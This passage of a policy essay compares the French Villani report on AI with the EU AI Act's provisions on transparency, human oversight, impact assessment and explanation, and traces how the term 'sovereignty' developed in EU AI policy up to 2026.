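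| Human control | In predictive policing, a human answers for every step | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee, override and stop them (Article 14) |
| Impact assessment | Designers assess the risk of discrimination | Certain deployers assess the effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) |
| Explanation | Public research on explainable models and interfaces | People can ask deployers to explain certain decisions (Article 86) |

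The transparency requirement in Article 13 of the Act entitles a bank that buys a credit-scoring system to information about it, but not the customer whom the bank turns down. Article 77 is closer to Villani's *auditabilité*. It lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request a system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests. Villani similarly wanted his experts to be available to the Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman.

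The AI Act requires human oversight for many more uses than Villani's proposal on policing covered. But Villani demanded that somebody be answerable, whereas Article 14 requires that somebody be able to intervene, which is a weaker guarantee if that person usually accepts the system's recommendations. The Act is stricter than Villani on one type of predictive policing, because it bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. It does not apply to military systems, for which Villani had also discussed human control.

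Villani's proposed impact assessment was meant for designers and concerned discrimination. The assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act covers all fundamental rights but binds only public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Most private employers that use AI in recruitment are therefore exempt. Both assessments probably derive from the GDPR's data protection impact assessment, which Villani used as his model and which Article 27 lets deployers build on.

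Article 86 goes further than the report because it gives individuals a right to an explanation, while Villani mostly wanted research. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. Unlike the GDPR's provisions on fully automated decisions, it can apply even when a human made the final choice. If Article 86 has a French precedent, it is more likely the Digital Republic Act of 2016, which already gave people a right to an explanation of public decisions based on algorithms.

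The drafting history also weakens the case for Villani's influence. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained neither Article 27 nor Article 86, and the European Parliament proposed both in 2023. The Act's recitals cite the expert group's 2019 guidelines but not the Villani report.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and delayed the duties for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The delay covers Articles 13, 14 and 27. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before those dates.

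### The return of sovereignty

"Sovereignty" is the term most likely to have come from France, though not from the Villani report. Macron had called for European sovereignty in digital technology in a speech at the Sorbonne in September 2017, when the mission had barely begun. The 2020 White Paper used "technological sovereignty", a phrase Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had already adopted. By then Thierry Breton, a former French finance minister, was the commissioner for the internal market. French politicians therefore helped spread the idea, but there is no sign that they needed Villani's report to do so.

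By 2025 the word "sovereignty" appeared in the title of Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for "tech sovereignty, security and democracy". The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 concentrated on computing power, including very large "AI gigafactories". Its Apply AI Strategy, published that October, encouraged public bodies to buy European AI, especially open-source tools. Encouraging them to buy European addresses Villani's complaint that Europe was naive about public contracts, but the Commission gives far more weight to computing power than he did.

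The Commission also began to measure sovereignty. Its October 2025 cloud framework rates suppliers on eight objectives, including their exposure to foreign law and their control over data and AI. Villani had wanted a doctrine of sovereignty covering the whole AI chain. The framework is a fairly close match, though again this is only a resemblance. The Commission's 2026 work programme, *Europe's Independence Moment*, announced a Cloud and AI Development Act with similar aims.

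Villani argued that sovereignty and ethics belonged together, because a Europe that depended on foreign technology could not choose its own rules. The French government has since been more willing to compromise one for the other. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, France and Germany backed a delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, arguing that European companies needed more time and simpler regulation.
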